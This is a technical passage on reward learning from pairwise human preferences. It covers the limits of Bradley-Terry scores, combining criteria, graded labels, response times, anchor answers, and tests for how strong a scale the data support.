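| Order | Any change that keeps higher scores higher | Picking the best answer |
| Meaningful differences | Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number | Comparing gaps, and averaging over uncertain outcomes |
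| Common units across criteria | Adding a different constant to each criterion, but multiplying all criteria by the same positive number | Adding criterion scores |

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to decide how strong a scale has to be. Ambiguity in the reward is harmless if all the reward functions that would produce the same data lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, the arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, because it shifts the reward of every answer to that prompt equally. But it does matter if the developer caps all scores at 5 before training.

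Even when a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, differences between its scores measure differences in value only if the log odds of each choice are proportional to the difference in value. Training on the scores assumes this. Suppose three answers have scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their strengths under Luce's choice axiom are then 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and both sets of numbers describe the same choices. One policy always gives the middle answer, and another gives the best and the worst half the time each. Both policies have an average score of 1, but their average strengths are 2.7 and 4.2, so the second policy rates higher by strength. Pairwise choices can't establish which average measures value.

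### What each model can recover

| Model | Condition | Resulting scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Every comparison has the same amount of logistic noise | One score with meaningful differences |
| Weights set by the prompt | The noise is constant within each prompt | A separate scale for each prompt |
| Hidden mixture | The data identify the criteria | A separate scale for each criterion |
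| Preference tree | The tree is correct and the comparisons reveal its branches | Total feature weight, up to a common multiplier |
| Pairwise threshold rule | The choices contain no cycle | An order |
| Score plus cyclic part | Each answer's cyclic part averages to zero over its comparisons | A score with meaningful differences, for one set of answers and one mix of pairs |

When the weights on the criteria depend on the prompt, the unit of the reward scale can also vary between prompts. This can happen if, for instance, annotators choose more noisily between poems than between programs.

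In a preference tree, the majority prefers the option with the greater total feature weight, so total weight is a consistent reward scale. This weight corresponds to Luce's strengths, and Bradley-Terry scores are the logarithms of those strengths. Training on the weight or on its logarithm can lead to different policies, as the gamble shows, so a developer has to choose between them.

A threshold rule can produce an order for one set of answers and a cycle once another answer joins them.

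Without the condition on the last model, the split between score and cyclic part is arbitrary. The 60/40 annotator's log odds fit a model in which all three answers score 0 and a second, unrestricted term accounts for everything. The same log odds fit equally well with score gaps of 0.034 and a cyclic part of 0.183 per pair. Requiring the cyclic parts to average to zero selects the second version. If all pairs are equally common, each answer's score is then its average log odds against the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as zero. Adding a new answer that loses heavily to A but narrowly to B and C therefore raises A's score relative to theirs.

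### Why criterion scores cannot simply be added

A mixture or a set of separately trained reward models can give every criterion a good scale but no way to combine the scales. The noise in people's choices sets the unit of a fitted score, so each criterion's score is in units of its own noise. People can tell which of two answers is shorter almost without error, so a reward model for brevity would have large gaps between scores even if nobody cared much about brevity.

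Suppose that one unit of noise on the 60/40 annotator's second criterion represents only an eighth as much value as one unit on the first. Converting the second criterion to the first one's units reverses the ranking:

| Answer | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2, as fitted | 60/40 mean | Criterion 2, converted | 60/40 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
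| C | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

A ranks first under the fitted scores, but C ranks first under the converted ones. Both sets of scores give the same choice probabilities because the noise shrinks along with the values. The order flips when a unit of criterion 2 is worth three eighths of a unit of criterion 1, and these comparisons can't show which side of that point is right, however many are collected.

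The 60/40 split doesn't help set the weights, because it measures how often each criterion decides the choice, while a weight is how many points on one criterion make up for a point on the other. An annotator who switches between criteria never balances one against the other, so the weights can't be inferred from their choices.

Rescaling both criteria to the same spread would put C first, since the second criterion's scores would shrink to a quarter of their size. But criteria with the same spread aren't necessarily equally important, and the spread depends on which answers are in the dataset.

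The same problem arises between prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the improvements as equally large. They prove that no training method can always find the developer's preferred language model from such choices alone, because that model may have to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another.

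Someone therefore has to make a value judgement about how much each criterion is worth, or ask people questions that make them trade one criterion for another.

### What pairwise labels leave open

Combining criteria isn't the only obstacle. Xing proves that labels can't separate an answer's value from the annotator's attention and default tendencies, such as a liking for familiar formats. With defaults included, the limited-attention model becomes

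log odds = default + attention × difference in value

Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.41. Very different explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of A minus value of B | Attention | Default in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to notice | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is better, but A has a more familiar format | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

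If defaults can vary freely between pairs, the model can fit any choices. Without defaults, the values still only have to agree with the majority choice in each pair, so the gaps between them can be any size. This is partly because the model allows so much freedom. If there are no defaults and attention is the same for every pair, the values can be recovered except for their zero and unit.

However, zero cycle sums don't rule out a bias. If each answer's format gives it a certain amount of appeal, the defaults are differences between these amounts. A Bradley-Terry model can then fit perfectly with scores that combine value and format, so a consistent reward scale may not measure value alone.

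Low attention also makes data less informative. Under Xing's lower bound, identifying the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 labels if attention times the difference in value is 0.1. Halving attention raises the minimum to 1,296.

Models in which an answer's appeal depends on its competitors have a similar problem. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let each option raise or lower the utility of every other option. For two answers, this gives

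log odds of A over B = effect of B on A − effect of A on B

If A's utility exceeds B's by 1 when the two are compared, B's presence may raise A's utility by 1, or A's presence may lower B's by 1. For ten answers, the model has 89 free parameters, but pairwise comparisons provide only 45 probabilities. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size never identify the model, even if a few numbers per answer describe all the effects. With at least four answers, choices from every pair and every group of three are enough to identify it. Without the groups of three, the model can still predict pairwise choices accurately, but its fitted effects can't be reliably interpreted.

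### Stated criteria and trade-off questions

If annotators judge one stated criterion at a time, developers know what each score is supposed to measure. They can then use overall comparisons to estimate how much each criterion counts relative to the others, as long as annotators weigh the criteria together in each comparison instead of switching from one criterion to another between comparisons.

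Take an annotator who blends the two criteria from the table with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The log odds of A over B are 1, so the weights must satisfy

−w₁ + 4w₂ = 1

Comparing B with C gives the same equation, and comparing A with C gives that equation doubled, so weights of 3 and 1 fit as well as 0.6 and 0.4. A fourth answer D, with scores of 1 and 0, would distinguish the two pairs of weights, because the annotator should choose C over D 64.6% of the time under the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and 95.3% of the time under 3 and 1. The fitted weights also adjust for each criterion's units. If criterion 2's scores were an eighth as large, its weight would be eight times as large, and the ranking would stay the same.

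Known criteria also make some context effects identifiable. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020), the weight on each feature shifts with the average features of the available options. A diner might care more about wine when the restaurants on offer are expensive. Tomlinson and Benson prove that choices identify all these shifts exactly when the options are varied enough. With five criteria there are 30 unknowns, so at least 30 different pairs are needed.

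In their formula for two criteria, the average level of each criterion may change the weight on the other. For example, the average level of correctness may change the weight on brevity. If the two effects are equal, one score is enough, because the pairwise log odds reduce to differences in that score. If they are unequal, the difference between them produces the same kind of cyclic term as a vector model with one plane, but with the stated criteria as coordinates.

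Trade-off questions measure the exchange rate more directly. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) give the example of an electric car that costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km, and ask what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive. Someone who answers €34,000 values the extra range at €4,000. The paper proves that a finite number of such questions can recover two people's value functions even if nobody knows who gave which answer. The proof requires error-free answers and value functions made of straight segments with known breakpoints. An annotator could similarly say how many extra words they would accept to have an error corrected, though people would probably find this harder than pricing a car.

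Whitfill and Slocum used money as the common unit. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. For a question about data structures, replacing the answer "#NAME?" with a complete one was worth 6.34, while a more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. The annotators reported that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6–10% longer.

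A language model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than one trained on ordinary choices. That comparison favours the payment data, because the other model was not trained on amounts of money and its Bradley-Terry scores are in a different unit. The amounts were also hypothetical. To make the amounts comparable across annotators, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

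### Graded preferences

Instead of reducing annotators' ratings of preference strength to binary labels, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn thresholds along with the scores:

P(rating above level k) = σ(score gap − threshold k)

where σ is the logistic function. If the threshold for "significantly better" is 2, a gap of 1.2 leads to that rating 31% of the time.

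In one experiment, 8-billion-parameter reward models were trained on HelpSteer2, which has seven levels of preference. On 448 new comparisons, the model with learned thresholds predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Adding thresholds to already trained reward models gave at best 16.1% and 48.7%, respectively. On RewardBench, the model with learned thresholds made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

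Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap in these errors fell from 3.827 to 0.501. This is weaker evidence of better calibration than it seems, because the two models' scores may have different scales. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training example falls between the correct thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 reduces the loss. They therefore penalise large thresholds, which helps determine the size of the scores. Dividing each model's error gaps by its typical gap would make the comparison fair.

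Graded labels give more information than binary ones about how much two responses differ on a criterion, but they don't put different criteria on a common scale. For example, "slightly better" on safety may matter more than "significantly better" on clarity.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of preference strengths. It groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks those in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to higher-ranked comparisons. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

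Ranking the gaps between scores can distinguish scales that rank the answers identically. In the earlier example, the two gaps are equal on the scale 0, 1, 2, but the upper gap is larger on the scale 1, 2.7, 7.4. With enough such comparisons, and under suitable assumptions, the order of the gaps determines the scores up to an added constant and a multiplier.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments per comparison:

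| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, relative to Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points higher |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

Agreement between people is the most successful signal but the least helpful for finding common units. It measures how often people make the same choice, so nearly everyone may agree about a spelling error even though it is trivial.

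### Response times

Response times are attractive because annotation software can record them without asking annotators anything extra. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that response times can reveal which option someone prefers without assumptions about the noise distribution, if the times satisfy a simple condition. Recovering the size of the preference requires a more specific model.

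*Preference Learning with Response Time*, a 2025 paper on adding decision times to reward learning, uses a diffusion model. Evidence drifts towards the better answer at a speed equal to the score gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries. Ignoring the times gives the Bradley-Terry model. If we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1,

average choice / average decision time = score gap / distance to a boundary

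The log odds depend on the gap multiplied by that distance, so the two measurements together separate the gap from the annotator's caution. Suppose annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time in each of two pairs, but take four times as long over the second. Under the model, the second gap is half as large as the first, and the annotators were twice as cautious with the second pair.

The visual experiment that Xing reanalyzed supports the basic relationship. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though people may look longer at what they are about to choose.

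Response times are harder to interpret when people compare AI answers. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may explain why their response times were uninformative. Response times can't reveal a flaw that nobody notices, since an annotator who overlooks a false claim may decide as quickly as if the claim were true. And because the diffusion model measures gaps relative to its own random fluctuations, response times alone don't put different criteria in common units.

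Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make a stronger case for response times in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, arguing that binary labels alone can't reveal a new person's preferences. Their proof covers a one-layer transformer that averages the labelled examples and applies a fixed linear formula to the result. The limitation comes from that formula, because the person in their setup follows a Bradley-Terry model with known features, and ordinary logistic regression could recover the weights from enough varied labels.

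### Anchor answers

An anchor is a reference answer that appears in many comparisons. Subtracting its score from the others removes the arbitrary constant shared by all scores for the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used variations of "I can't answer that" as the anchor for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for a language model's answers to the prompt.

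They then replaced each raw score with the logarithm of the answer's probability of beating the anchor. This changes how criteria combine:

| Answer | Beats the helpfulness anchor | Beats the harmlessness anchor | Sum of raw scores | Probability of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| 2 | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sums are equal because the rise from 90% to 99% on harmlessness offsets the large drop in helpfulness, but the transformed scores favour the first answer. The last column assumes that the judgments on the two criteria are independent for a given answer.

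An anchor fixes the zero point of each criterion's scale but not its unit. If judgments of harmlessness became less noisy, the probability that an answer beats the harmlessness anchor would change even if the answers stayed the same. Aiming for answers that are good on every criterion is also a value judgement, though developers can state it openly.

### A sequence of tests

Developers can check how strong a scale their data support in four steps:

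1. **Check the loop sums.** Collect closed triples from individual annotators. An anchor makes this cheaper, because comparing it with two answers that are already a pair completes a triple. Then compare the loop sums with those in simulated Bradley-Terry data, as Xing did for the Arena votes.
2. **Refit with a different mix of pairs.** Give rare kinds of comparison more weight, or train on fewer near-copies, while keeping the amount of data similar. The 60/40 annotator's fitted ranking reversed when one pair became more common. Changes larger than those between repeated training runs suggest that the scores depend on how the developer chose the pairs.
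3. **Compare the likelihood of held-out choices.** Fit a mixture, tree or vector model and test whether it assigns higher probabilities than Bradley-Terry to new human choices. Accuracy is too crude, because it ignores how confident the predictions are. For the 60/40 annotator, even a perfect model would need about 1,900 held-out comparisons to show an advantage of two standard errors. To test for cycles in particular, hold out one comparison from each triple and predict it from the other two.
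4. **Check that the scale stays stable.** Fit the model separately to different annotators and compare the score gaps on the same new answers. Kaufmann and colleagues' Pearson distance correlation suits this purpose, since it compares the sizes of gaps and ignores differences in unit. They designed it to compare predicted values with true ones, but it works equally well for two fitted scales.

For a reward model with several criteria, the fourth step should also include changing the unit of each criterion and recording the point at which the best answer changes. In the 60/40 example, that point is three eighths. If people could reasonably disagree about which side of it is right, the developer needs trade-off data or has to choose the weights openly.
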